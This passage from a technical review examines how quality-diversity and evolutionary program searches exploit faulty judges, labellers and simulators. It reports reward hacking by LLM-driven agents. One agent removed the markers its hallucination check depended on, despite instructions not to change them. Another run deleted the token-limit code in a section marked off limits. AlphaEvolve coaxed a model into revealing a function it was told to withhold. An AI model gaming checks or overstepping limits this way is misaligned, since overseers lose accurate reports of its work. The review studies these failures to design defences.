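where $z_i$ is the learned descriptor of solution $i$, $D$ is the distance between two descriptors and $m$ is a margin. This moves similar solutions closer together until the dissimilar one is farther away by at least $m$. The method collects new judgements as the archive grows, because descriptors learned from poor early solutions may not suit better ones.

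On robot tasks with hand-written scores, Ding and colleagues' method worked about as well as hand-designed descriptors. For images generated from text, they report that the method increased variety and that users responded more favourably to the results.

Human feedback of this kind cannot correct a faulty quality score, but it might limit how many cells an exploit fills. For example, if people considered all the self-praising stories alike, the learned descriptor would place them close together, where they would compete for a few cells.

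Another approach is to give the judge more complete instructions. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to break each task into specific requirements and a second to mark each requirement as met or not met. A candidate's score was the fraction of requirements it met, and the search revised the candidate using written feedback on its failures. On a software benchmark, the method met 61.9% of requirements, compared with 39.9% for the best rival system.

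That search had no archive and kept only four candidates over three rounds of revision, so it put little selection pressure on the judge. On one reasoning benchmark, the same judge guided the search and gave the final scores, so those scores could not reveal errors it made in both roles.

### How well newer judges agree with people

Some newer judges match human readers closely when nothing has optimised against them. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) asked three people to compare 120 pairs of creative texts. A 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model agreed with the majority 81% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 79% of the time.

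A language model's scores for individual texts can be much less reliable than its choices between two texts. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a language model's scores for human-written stories with human ratings on 11 subjective qualities. The rank correlation exceeded 0.30 only for elaboration, which is closely related to length and level of detail. These results are compatible because choosing the better of two texts is a different task from scoring one text for a quality such as surprise.

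Neither study tested what happens when a search uses the judge's scores to choose winners. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise a language model's score. The program learned to wrap every explanation in standard phrases full of the judge's preferred keywords. The judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases the researchers had used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Agreement on a small tuning set can therefore overstate how well a judge matches human labels, even before optimisation begins.

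A second judge can help detect the problem during training. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) describes training a model to solve maths problems with a reward for using varied approaches, as judged by a Qwen model. Variety fell by 18% during training according to the Qwen model, and by 38% according to a GPT model that played no part in the reward and that the researchers had calibrated against human judgements. By the GPT model's measure, the trained model's solutions were also less varied than those of a model trained without any reward for variety.

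## When the judge also decides which cell a solution belongs to

When researchers rewarded a model for solving maths problems in varied ways, the Qwen judge misjudged how much the solutions differed, not how good they were. If a model that assigns solutions to an archive's cells makes this kind of error, it can put a solution in an empty cell where it doesn't belong. The solution then enters the archive even if its score is accurate.

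### An archive that fills without becoming more varied

Suppose an archive sorts stories into four cells by genre (romance or horror) and ending (happy or tragic), and all the stories are scored accurately. The language model that assigns the cells tends to go by how a story is described in its first line. The search starts with story A, a romance with a happy ending, and then produces copies of A with new first lines.

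| New story | Cell the model assigns | Score | Result | Filled cells | Kinds really present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | romance, happy | 6 | enters | 1 of 4 | 1 |
| A, introduced as a tragic romance | romance, tragic | 5 | cell empty, enters | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| A, introduced as cheerful horror | horror, happy | 5 | cell empty, enters | 3 of 4 | 1 |
| A, introduced as tragic horror | horror, tragic | 5 | cell empty, enters | 4 of 4 | 1 |
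| B, a real tragic horror story | horror, tragic | 4 | loses to the copy, discarded | 4 of 4 | 1 |

Coverage rises from 25% to 100% and the QD score from 6 to 21, but the archive still contains only happy romances. A reader who filed the four elites correctly would put them all in one cell, where only A would survive, and the QD score would drop back to 6. Checking the quality of the stories would not reveal the problem, and neither would re-evaluation by the same model if it repeated its labels.

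The last copy also kept out the first real horror story. A horror story scoring above 5 would have replaced the copy, so the damage from misfiling lasts longest in cells where good solutions are hard to find.

Fooling the judge about which cell a solution belongs to can be easier than fooling it about how good the solution is. A solution with an inflated score still has to beat the current elite in its cell, and that elite's score rises with each replacement. A solution wrongly placed in an empty cell has nothing to beat. But each cell is empty only once, so opportunities for this exploit shrink as the archive fills.

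### Programming puzzles with false descriptions

*Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a search for Python programming puzzles in which this happened. Each puzzle is a short program that tests whether an answer is valid. The score is measured rather than learned. A language model attempts each puzzle 50 times, the Python interpreter checks its answers, and the score is the percentage of attempts that fail. ACES discards puzzles that the model never solves.

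A language model called the labeller decides which cell a puzzle belongs to by listing which of 20 programming skills, such as recursion, the puzzle requires. Each combination of skills has its own cell, and there are 21,700 cells. The search starts with 155 existing puzzles, so more than 99% of the cells are empty at first and would accept any solvable puzzle, however easy.

For each new batch, ACES picks a target combination of skills at random and prompts another language model, the generator, for puzzles that need them. In preliminary experiments, the generator also wrote a description of each puzzle. It produced simple, generic puzzles and listed the target skills in the descriptions even when the puzzles didn't require them. The labeller relied on the descriptions and assigned these puzzles to rare combinations of skills.

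ACES then spread the false descriptions through the way it chooses examples. Each prompt to the generator contains three archived puzzles, drawn from the filled cells closest to the target. A puzzle alone in its cell is used every time the search draws on that cell, while each of 50 puzzles in a cell would be used in only some of the draws. ACES prefers harder puzzles within a cell, but this has no effect when the cell holds only one. The misfiled puzzles therefore appeared in prompts too often, and the generator produced more like them.

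*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, reports that this happened in an ablation, a test run with one part of the system reduced. The starting archive contained only three puzzles. The labeller repeated the skills named in the generator's comments, and most of the cells filled with irrelevant code. The small starting archive may have made the problem worse, because the first false descriptions would quickly have become a large share of the available examples.

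The remedy was to stop showing the labeller the generator's description, which was written to match the target. According to Pourcel and colleagues, a language model now writes the description in a separate request that does not mention the target skills, and the labeller reads this version along with the code. Dharna and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which the labeller sees only the code. Both arrangements reduce the problem but may not eliminate it, since names and comments in the code could still suggest a skill.

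The labeller also made ordinary mistakes. On 60 puzzles the researchers labelled by hand, 71% of the skills it listed were correct, and it found 75% of the skills that were present. These errors add up because a puzzle's cell depends on its whole combination of skills. If the labeller had an independent 75% chance of finding each skill, it would find all three skills in a three-skill puzzle only 42% of the time.

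Pourcel and colleagues therefore also measured variety by how far apart the puzzles were in three embedding spaces. Searches that used the skill labels produced the most varied puzzles in all three, so at least some of their variety was real. Another search defined its cells using one of the three embedding models. Its puzzles were relatively varied in that model's space but less so in the other two, which suggests that a search can inflate whichever measure of variety it optimises.

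When the researchers trained small language models on each set of puzzles, the least varied set led to the best results on existing test puzzles. One possible reason is that less of the effort in the more varied searches went into puzzles resembling the test.

### Language models rewarded for being different

A similar problem can arise without an archive, when training rewards a language model for giving varied responses. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, sample a group of $k$ responses to each prompt, usually four. An embedding model turns each response $y_i$ into a vector $\phi(y_i)$ of length 1. Leaving out a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, training raises

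$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x,y_i) + \alpha \log\det(L+I), \qquad L_{ij}=\phi(y_i)\cdot\phi(y_j)$$

where $r$ is the quality reward, $\alpha$ sets the weight of diversity and $I$ is the identity matrix. The determinant of $L$ is the squared volume that the vectors span, which is zero if two responses have the same embedding. Adding $I$ keeps the logarithm from going to minus infinity.

They use a volume because a model can exploit the average distance between responses. Suppose four responses form two identical pairs that point in opposite directions. Their average cosine distance, which is 1 minus the dot product, is 1.33. Four responses at right angles to one another average only 1, although no two are alike. The determinant of $L+I$ is 5 for the pairs and 16 for the four different responses, so it ranks the two groups correctly.

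Chen and colleagues saw this difference when they trained models to recommend a city to visit and sampled each model 100 times. The model trained with only a quality reward recommended Tokyo 97 times. The model trained with average distance as the diversity term recommended New Orleans or Asheville 85 times. The model trained with the determinant named 11 cities, although three of them accounted for 86 recommendations.

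On school maths problems, the determinant did not prevent another exploit. The quality reward was a hand-written check of the final answer, and the models learned to give the correct answer and then add irrelevant text. One model worked out that a girl named Gretchen had 110 coins and then began a problem about sums of powers of five. The check ignored everything after the answer, but the embedding covered the whole response, so irrelevant text raised the diversity reward without lowering the quality reward.

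This stopped when Chen and colleagues replaced the exact check with a reward model that scored the entire response, so irrelevant text could lower the quality reward. But the reward model is a learned judge, which can make errors of its own. The judges in Shihab and Afrin's experiments read every step, yet gave higher scores to wrong answers padded with verification.

Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the answer check and multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and response embeddings, which should have reduced the reward for text unrelated to the prompt. Instead, the model added text that was superficially related to the prompt but didn't help answer the question. For example, after correctly adding up a man's lunches and breaks, it invented and solved a problem about how long he walks his dog.

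Other training methods restrict when diversity earns a reward. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) points out that on hard problems, a diversity reward is much easier to obtain than a correct answer. Its method caps the diversity reward and gives it only to correct solutions. The correctness requirement would not have stopped the padding in Chen and colleagues' experiments, because those answers were correct. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards diversity only when a reward model scores the response above a threshold set for each prompt. It also adds penalties for superficial differences.

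The equivalent in an archive would be a minimum score for entering an empty cell. This would exclude solutions with false labels only if they were poor. In the four-cell example, a minimum of 5 would have admitted all three copies of A and rejected the real horror story.

### Measured and learned descriptors

A measured descriptor comes from a fixed calculation, such as where a robot finished or whether a program calls itself. A false description cannot affect the result, as it did with the ACES puzzles. But a fixed calculation can record differences that don't matter. A pointless recursive call still counts as recursion, and the robots that drove out of the maze into empty space did finish somewhere new. An unexpected entry can also be a real discovery, like the robot gait found in a cell that researchers had expected to stay empty.

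Nobody has a formula that could replace a model for features such as genre, and the judge in the story study agreed with readers about as often as readers agreed with each other. Learned descriptors can also work well as part of a training reward. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a trained model to group responses by more than their wording. They report that rewarding diversity this way also improved response quality.

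*EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) combined both kinds of descriptor in a search for varied database queries. A language model assigned each query to one of 24 general approaches, and a parser added structural features, such as whether the query joined tables or contained a subquery. A hand-written quality check required each query to run and return the same result as a reference query. The number of filled cells rose from 1,132 to 2,708 over the search.

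They then measured variety without the labeller, using only the structure of the queries. They also built a second archive by sampling the same number of queries without a targeted search. Two elites for the same question used different strategies 66.2% of the time in the first archive and 45.5% in the second, so the search had found real variety. However, about a third of the first archive's pairs used the same strategy by this measure, despite being in different cells. Some of these may be labelling errors, while others may reflect distinctions that the structural measure missed. The check was only partly independent, because the parser's features contributed to both the cells and the final measure.

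A language model can also choose what to measure without classifying individual solutions. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), the model proposes functions that compute a descriptor from a robot's behaviour. Solutions then have no labeller to mislead, but the function may be poor. The paper notes that getting a descriptor that seems relevant is easy, but getting one that guides exploration and yields useful variety is much harder. Its method therefore tries several candidates.

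### Descriptors with many dimensions

Hand-designed descriptors usually have fewer than ten features, whereas an embedding can have hundreds. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied distortion, in which a large share of possible solutions have similar descriptors. Distortion can occur with two features but tends to be worse with many. Suppose one solution in ten has an extreme value on any given feature, and the features are independent. Then one in 100 is extreme on both of two features, and one in 10 billion is extreme on all of ten. Most of the descriptor space is very hard to reach, and solutions crowd into the rest.

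The cells also become coarser. A grid of 10,000 cells has 100 intervals per feature with two features, but only about 2.5 with ten.

Tjanaka and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a mathematical benchmark with a hand-written score. One version used two features and the other used ten, and both archives had 10,000 cells. The algorithm was CMA-MAE, a relative of MAP-Elites that steers towards solutions expected to improve the archive most. It produced 540 solutions per round, but in the ten-feature version these eventually landed in only about 30 cells, an average of about 18 solutions per cell.

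CMA-MAE measures improvement by comparing a solution's score with a value stored for its cell. Two solutions with the same score in the same cell therefore show the same improvement, even if one is closer to unexplored territory, and the search stalls. Tjanaka and colleagues replaced the stored values with a neural network that predicts a value from the solution's descriptor. Because the predictions vary smoothly, two solutions in the same cell can get different values, and their search kept exploring after CMA-MAE had stalled.

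Distortion hides variety by putting different solutions in the same cell, whereas misfiling spreads similar solutions across several cells, making them look more varied than they are. If the score came from a learned judge, distortion would also increase the error in each winner's score, because more candidates would compete for each cell. In the earlier model, where quality and error vary equally, the highest-scoring of 18 candidates has an expected error of 1.3, compared with 0 for a candidate with no competition.

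Distortion could also make misfiling more likely. If ordinary solutions fall into only a few cells, odd inputs that the descriptor misclassifies may be the easiest way to reach the other cells. The padded maths answers fit this explanation, since correct solutions to the same problem tend to be similar and irrelevant text sets them apart. A search that explores a learned descriptor space more thoroughly might therefore find more of these odd inputs as well as more real variety.

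## Parent selection: how an exploit spreads, with evidence from evolved programs

Once an exploit occupies a cell, the search can select it as a parent, and its offspring can take over other cells. This is called goal switching, and it also happened between ImageNet classes. In the ACES puzzle search, false skill labels spread in a related way, through the examples used in prompts.

### How goal switching helps a search

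A feature that evolved in one cell can be useful in another. *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) measured the effect of this by limiting how offspring could move between cells. In its algorithm, each cell covers several objectives, and an offspring replaces the cell's elite if it wins a vote among them. With five objectives per cell, the search reached an overall score of 1.09 when offspring could not move to other cells. The score rose to 1.18 when each offspring could replace one elite in any cell, and to 1.19 when it could replace any number. Replacements between cells were more common when the cells shared objectives.

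In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) offer a reason why offspring can succeed in a cell unlike their parent's. Elites from different cells often share features, so they occupy only a small part of the space of possible solutions. Vassiliades and Mouret proposed using these similarities to make new candidates so that the search needs fewer evaluations.

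If the score comes from a faulty judge, the features the elites share may include whatever the judge overrates. Goal switching would then spread an exploit across the archive just as it spreads a useful discovery, and a method that builds candidates from what the elites have in common might spread it faster.

### Exploits that work in every cell and exploits tied to one

How far an exploit spreads depends on whether it still works in a different cell. Suppose an archive sorts stories into 100 cells by genre and setting. The judge overrates any story that ends by praising itself, so that trick works in every cell. The judge also overrates lists of ghostly noises, but only in horror stories set on ships, so that trick works in just one.

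At the start, one cell holds an exploit and the other 99 hold honest stories. At each step the search picks a random elite as the parent. A child of an exploit keeps the trick half the time, and every child is equally likely to land in any cell. A story with a working trick beats any honest story. If the trick works everywhere and $I$ of the $N$ cells already hold it, the next child spreads it to a new cell with probability

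$$\frac{I}{N}\times\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{N-I}{N}$$

The three factors are the chances that the parent has the trick, that the child keeps it, and that the child lands in a cell without it. Adding up the expected waits gives the expected time for the trick to fill the archive. The table also shows a pool that keeps the 100 highest-scoring stories of any kind, where each new exploit pushes out an honest story.

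| | Archive with 100 cells | Pool of the 100 highest scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Trick that works on every kind of story | fills all 100 places after about 2,070 children | fills all 100 after about 1,040 |
| Trick that works on one kind | never fills more than 1 | fills all 100 after about 104,000 |

Cells only double the time the general trick needs to spread. But they stop the tied trick completely, whereas the pool would eventually contain only stories about ghostly ships. This would probably happen much sooner than the table suggests, because real children tend to resemble their parents.

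The example assumes that every elite is equally likely to become a parent. Many searches favour high scorers, which gives an exploit more offspring.

### Programs that keep everything

Some of the clearest records of exploits spreading come from searches in which a language model rewrites programs. The search picks a parent program, the language model edits it, and an evaluator runs and scores the result. Many of these systems use islands, which are separate populations that occasionally exchange their best programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines islands with MAP-Elites, and OpenEvolve is an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve.

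Most of these evaluators are tests, simulators or scoring code, not learned judges. The results therefore show how search pressure finds loopholes and how parent selection spreads them, but not how common such loopholes are in learned judges.

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to evolve programs that save memory when a language model reads a long prompt. The model stores data about every token (a word or part of a word), and the program selects which tokens' data to keep. In the final test, each program had to discard the data for 88% of the tokens. Scoring code then measured the model's performance on a long-text benchmark.

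They launched four runs of 500 rounds each, with various settings meant to increase diversity. Temperature controls how random the language model's edits are.

| Islands | Temperature | Score at first | Score with the loophole closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.7 | no exploit reported | 28.9 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| 9 | 1.2 | no exploit reported | 20.6 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 95.6 | 27.0 |

The two scores of 95.6 were suspiciously close to the 95.7 that the model reached when it discarded no tokens. In both runs, the language model had deleted the few characters of code that cut the ranked list of tokens to the permitted number. The programs therefore kept every token, and the evaluator never checked the count. When Poudel and colleagues restored the missing code, the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0.

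An earlier run with three islands had no reported exploit. With only one run per setting, we can't tell whether the extra islands made the exploit more likely, but they did not prevent it.

The cells could not stop the trick from spreading either. Each island had its own MAP-Elites grid, which sorted programs by length and by how different their code was. Deleting a few characters has little effect on these two measures, and the trick works with any method of ranking tokens, so it could work in every cell, as the self-praising ending could.

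The exploit also hid the difference between a mediocre program and a very bad one. Once a program keeps every token, its method of ranking them has no effect on the score, so selection can no longer preserve or improve that method.

In a longer run with 12 islands, an honest program led with a score of 90.7 after 1,073 rounds. By round 1,264, a program from an unrelated island led with 95.6 because of the same deletion. The deleted code was in a section marked off limits, but OpenEvolve did not enforce the marking. Poudel and colleagues report that the search did not keep the honest program.

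### An archive that kept the honest solution

An archive is more likely to retain honest solutions if new solutions don't have to replace old ones. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a search that keeps this kind of archive for coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to work on software. The agents rewrite their own code, and every agent in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent.

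One experiment was meant to stop agents from hallucinating tool use, which means writing out the result of a command without running it. The agents' code recorded each real use of a tool with special markers. Hand-written checking code then looked for those markers in text written by the language model, where they would show that the model was imitating a tool.

One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers, which its instructions had said not to change. With no markers to imitate, the checking code found nothing wrong, although the agent had not solved the problem. Keeping only the top scorer would have kept the exploit, but the archive also contained an agent that had scored 1.67 without cheating, the second-highest score in 150 rounds.

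The researchers hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification. They found that exploits were more frequent when the agents could see it.

### From a rare discovery to a third of the programs

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports how much of a population one exploit can fill. It examines 600 runs of three program-evolution methods on five tasks, with 200 rounds per run. In one task, a program had to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finished quickly. Some programs scheduled only 3, and the hand-written scorer gave the highest-scoring of these about five times the score of an honest program.

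Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended with such a program as their best. In the worst of the three, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached that score. If each of the three runs discovered the exploit once, the rate was about one discovery per 8,000 programs. At that rate, 69 separate discoveries in one run would be practically impossible, so nearly all the copies must have come from inheritance.

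The 69 programs had different code but all used the same exploit. An archive that sorted them by code differences could therefore have looked varied even though every program in it skipped 297 transactions.

### How much a child may change

Larger changes give a search more ways to reach a loophole. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) evolved programs for ten problems in computer systems and scored them with simulators and other programmed evaluators. They report that exploits were significantly more frequent, and subtler, when the language model could rewrite a whole file instead of making small edits to a designated part.

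In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a program was supposed to assign models to graphics processors without exceeding the memory limit. A full rewrite deleted the variable that held the limit and caught the resulting error, so the program kept running. In another, a program was supposed to find cheap routes for sending data between cloud providers, and a full rewrite left out some of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90%. They give no counts for either kind of edit, so the size of the effect is unknown.

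In a third case, the task was to spread the parts of a large language model, called experts, across processors so that each processor had a similar load. One program got a good score for load balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Cheng and colleagues closed this loophole by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

Restricting the language model to small edits is not enough to prevent exploits, since the one in the cache study required deleting only a few characters. Small edits may even help an exploit survive, because a child that differs little from its parent is more likely to inherit it. In the story example, this would raise the middle factor above one half.

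Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites when the search needs more structural variety. By their account, then, allowing full rewrites increases both diversity and exploits.

### Keeping exploits out of the parent pool

When a search favors high-scoring parents, one exploit can produce most of the offspring. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, built a system called Vesper, which has five islands but no MAP-Elites grid. Vesper draws 70% of parents from the top fifth of programs by score. Each island holds at most five programs, so if the rule applies to each island separately, the top fifth is a single program. If that program were an exploit, it would be the parent 70% of the time, compared with 20% under random choice. It would also be the first program chosen when the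 islands exchange their best programs.

Ishibashi and colleagues warn that exploits can dominate parent selection in this way until further search is effectively meaningless. Vesper therefore has a second language model inspect each program's code after scoring, and excludes any program the model considers an exploit from the parent pool. This check is a learned judge, but it determines only whether a program can become a parent, not its score.

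Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square, where hand-written code scored each program by the sum of the circles' radii. The best known packings score about 2.636. Without the check, the stronger of two language models produced programs with scores above 10 billion. To compare the results fairly, they excluded all scores above 3 after these runs finished. In some runs, the language model could consult a database of earlier attempts.

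| Language model writing the programs | Database of earlier attempts | Programs flagged as exploits | Best score with the check | Best score without it, above 3 excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (stronger) | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (stronger) | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini (weaker) | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini (weaker) | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

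Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the check improved the search with the stronger model, but in every row the best score was the same or lower with the check. One likely reason is that the check used up part of the token budget. With the stronger model and no database, Vesper produced 338 programs with the check and 452 without it. Each figure comes from only two runs.

The huge scores evidently did not stop the search from finding an excellent honest packing. It may have found the packing before the first exploit appeared, or on an island that the exploit had not reached. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report when the exploits appeared or how many descendants they had, so their account of exploits taking over parent selection is plausible but unmeasured. They also don't report how many exploits the check missed, and any it missed could still have offspring.

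The difference between the two models is clearer. The weaker model's programs never scored above 3, even without the check, which supports the finding that it produced no exploits. The stronger model regularly found loopholes in the same evaluator.

Some systems limit how often one program becomes a parent. ShinkaEvolve, which Cheng and colleagues also tested, favours programs that are novel or have few offspring, and uses only programs that pass a correctness check. The preference for few offspring should slow the spread of an exploit that passes the check, but the preference for novelty could speed it up if the exploit's code looks unusual. Cheng and colleagues do not compare how often exploits spread in the different systems.

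### A language model inside the evaluation

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the search exploited flaws in the evaluation instead of solving the problem. Some of the flaws were in hand-written code. For example, an evaluator meant to check that a function is positive everywhere might test only a finite set of points, so the function could be negative between them and still pass.

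The example closest to a learned judge involved a language model. The evolved programs played a game in which they earned 1,000 units for each hidden function they identified. They could pay 1 unit to see the function's value at a point, or 10 units to ask a simple question of a language model that knew the function. The researchers had told this model never to reveal the function completely.

AlphaEvolve found phrasings of questions that sometimes led the model to reveal the function. One answer began, "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic or not is straightforward". After that, selection preserved the trick and made it more efficient, and the best programs differed mainly in how quickly they could extract the function.

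Code, rather than the language model, judged quality by checking whether each guess was close enough to the hidden function. So the programs' answers could be correct even though their method defeated the purpose of the game. Georgiev and colleagues had used a very cheap model because testing each program took hundreds of questions. When they restricted it to answering "yes" or "no", the game worked better, but the model often gave wrong answers. A more reliable model might have avoided both problems.

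*Reward hacking prevention*, Google Cloud's guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that the search may find inputs that produce artificially high scores, for example through rounding errors or leaked test data. It recommends putting the scoring code in a file the language model cannot see.

### What a search gains by choosing parents

Independent sampling uses no parents. A language model writes every program from the task description alone, so it can find an exploit by chance, but later programs can't inherit it. Whether giving up parents is worthwhile depends on how much programs improve by building on earlier ones.

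Comparisons of evolution with independent sampling usually give both methods the same number of programs. Oved and colleagues point out that this favours evolution, whose prompts are longer because they include earlier programs. In their runs, an evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent one took 4,000 to 6,000. With the same number of tokens, independent sampling gets about six times as many attempts.

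Evolution's largest apparent advantage was on the transaction task, where one method's best score was 5.06 times that of sampling. That score came from the program that scheduled 3 of the 300 transactions. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02.

After such corrections and with equal tokens, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task, including one in which sampling was slightly ahead. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was 23% to 28% higher. That problem asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. These results somewhat favour sampling, because the comparison ended at a budget where sampling had nearly levelled off but evolution was still improving.

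These results are for GPT-5 mini, and evolution's advantage depends on the language model. On the three systems tasks, it averaged about 2% with GPT-5 mini but 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Where the advantage is small, a search loses little by generating each program without a parent, which stops exploits from spreading by inheritance. But each extra attempt is another chance to find an exploit independently, and if the user keeps only the top-scoring program, one exploit is enough to spoil the result.

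Oved and colleagues did not separate the benefit of an archive from that of revising earlier programs. In its main experiments, *Darwin Godel Machine* compared its archive with a version that always modified the most recent working agent. The archive version did better on two programming benchmarks, both scored by tests. On one, it raised the share of solved tasks from 20% to 50% in 80 rounds. The best agent's line of descent included two drops in score, so a search that accepted only improvements would have ended that line.

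The researchers also tested that agent on the benchmark it had not evolved on. It solved 28.9% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the original agent, so at least part of the improvement was real.

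## Simulators as judges: evidence from evolutionary robotics

Some of the evolved programs scored well because a simulator failed to check something. In robotics, a simulator can also get the physics wrong, so the same controller may make a robot walk well in simulation but badly in reality. But roboticists can test an elite on a real robot, and few studies of learned judges have a comparable outside check.

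### The reality gap

A search for a robot controller can need hundreds of thousands of evaluations, which would take too long on a physical robot and wear it out. Researchers therefore usually compute the scores in a simulator. They call the difference between the simulation and the world the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes it as many separate gaps, each caused by something physical that the simulator reproduces inaccurately. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) cites performance losses as high as 24–30% when vision-based controllers move to real robots.

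Selection tends to widen the gap because, as with any other judge, it favours the controllers that the simulator overrates.

Simulators and learned judges are both fixed substitutes for a measurement that is impractical to repeat. Both can make consistent errors, which re-evaluating a solution with the same simulator or judge cannot reveal. The simulator often computes a solution's descriptor as well as its score, so it can also put the solution in the wrong cell.

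But a programmer who notices an error in a simulator can often find the faulty rule in its physics code and change it, whereas a learned judge's errors come from training, and there is no such rule to correct. A real trial also shows how far a robot walks, but two readers may disagree about whether a story is good.

### Exploits of physics code

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, published 32 accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the researchers running them. In these six, the search took advantage of an error in a simulator or physical model:

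| What the search was for | What it found | The error |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming creatures | Rapid twitching of small body parts | Calculation errors built up in fast motion and supplied free energy |
| Jumping creatures | Knocking two corners of the body together | A collision bug threw the creature into the air |
| Soft walking robots | Bodies of only a few cells, which vibrated across the ground | Small bodies got long time steps, so cells sank into the ground and the simulator pushed them out |
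| Brakes for landing aircraft | An enormous braking force | The number was too large to store, so the simulator sometimes recorded zero force |
| Video game robots that avoid walls | A wiggle that carried them up the walls | A bug in the game engine |
| Low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | All the atoms at the same point | The energy model did not rule this out |

In each case the search was trying to raise a score, and the account mentions no archive. Only two of the collection's robot stories mention MAP-Elites, and neither describes faulty physics. In one, the goal was for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. MAP-Elites found ways of hitting the box that forced the gripper's fingers apart, after which the arm could grip the box and carry it.

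This is not evidence that archives avoid physics exploits, because Lehman and colleagues picked the most striking of 90 submissions, and several of the exploits date from the 1990s, long before MAP-Elites existed. An archive search using the same swimming simulator could also have found the twitching, and might have kept it in every cell where it worked.

Fixing the code sometimes solved the problem. Karl Sims, who evolved the swimming and jumping creatures, repaired both errors, and later creatures moved in physically realistic ways. In the carbon project, the physicists changed their model so that atoms could not overlap, but the results of the next search violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

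Other stories in the collection involve accurate physics but a poorly chosen score. Sims first scored walking creatures by average speed over ten seconds, and they evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over. In a later project, the score for jumping was the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole and somersaulted, which lifted the foot of the pole off the ground. A real trial can reveal errors in a simulator, but it would not reveal that these scores measured the wrong thing, because a real body of the same shape should fall in the same way and get the same score.

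A trial on real hardware can also be too narrow. Adrian Thompson evolved electronic circuits directly on a chip to tell two signals apart. The search found a circuit that did this perfectly, but it depended on the temperature in the laboratory and on peculiarities of that chip.

### An archive of walking gaits

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) built an archive of gaits in simulation and used it to help a damaged robot walk again. The robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers defined each gait. A gait's score was the distance the robot moved forward in five seconds, and its descriptor was the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. They divided that fraction into five levels per leg, which gave the archive $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells.

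MAP-Elites ran for 40 million evaluations, about two weeks on one computer, in a simulation of an undamaged robot walking on flat ground. It filled about 13,000 cells. It had already filled about that many after 20 million evaluations, with gaits that averaged 0.22 metres per second. Random sampling had filled about 8,600 after the same number of evaluations, with gaits that averaged 0.06 metres per second.

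One cell in the grid was for gaits in which no foot touches the ground. The researchers expected it to stay empty, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues classify this as an unexpected but valid solution. The descriptor recorded only foot contact, so the gait belonged in that cell.

The search evaluated 40 million candidates and filled 13,000 cells, so each elite was the best of about 3,000 candidates on average. In the earlier model of rare exploits, if one candidate in 1,000 were an unbeatable exploit, about 95% of these elites would be exploits. The archive was useful on the real robot, so unbeatable exploits were probably much rarer than that.

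The controllers may be one reason. Each motor repeated a smooth movement once per second, which left little room for the rapid twitching that Sims's creatures used. If so, the restricted controllers, rather than diversity, kept some exploits out of the archive.

### How real trials correct the simulated scores

When the damaged robot's performance drops, it starts trying gaits from the archive. Cully and colleagues call the whole method Intelligent Trial and Error. It begins with the simulated scores as predictions and corrects them after each real trial:

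$$\mu(x) = \hat f(x) + \mathbf{k}^{\top}K^{-1}(\mathbf{r}-\hat{\mathbf{f}})$$

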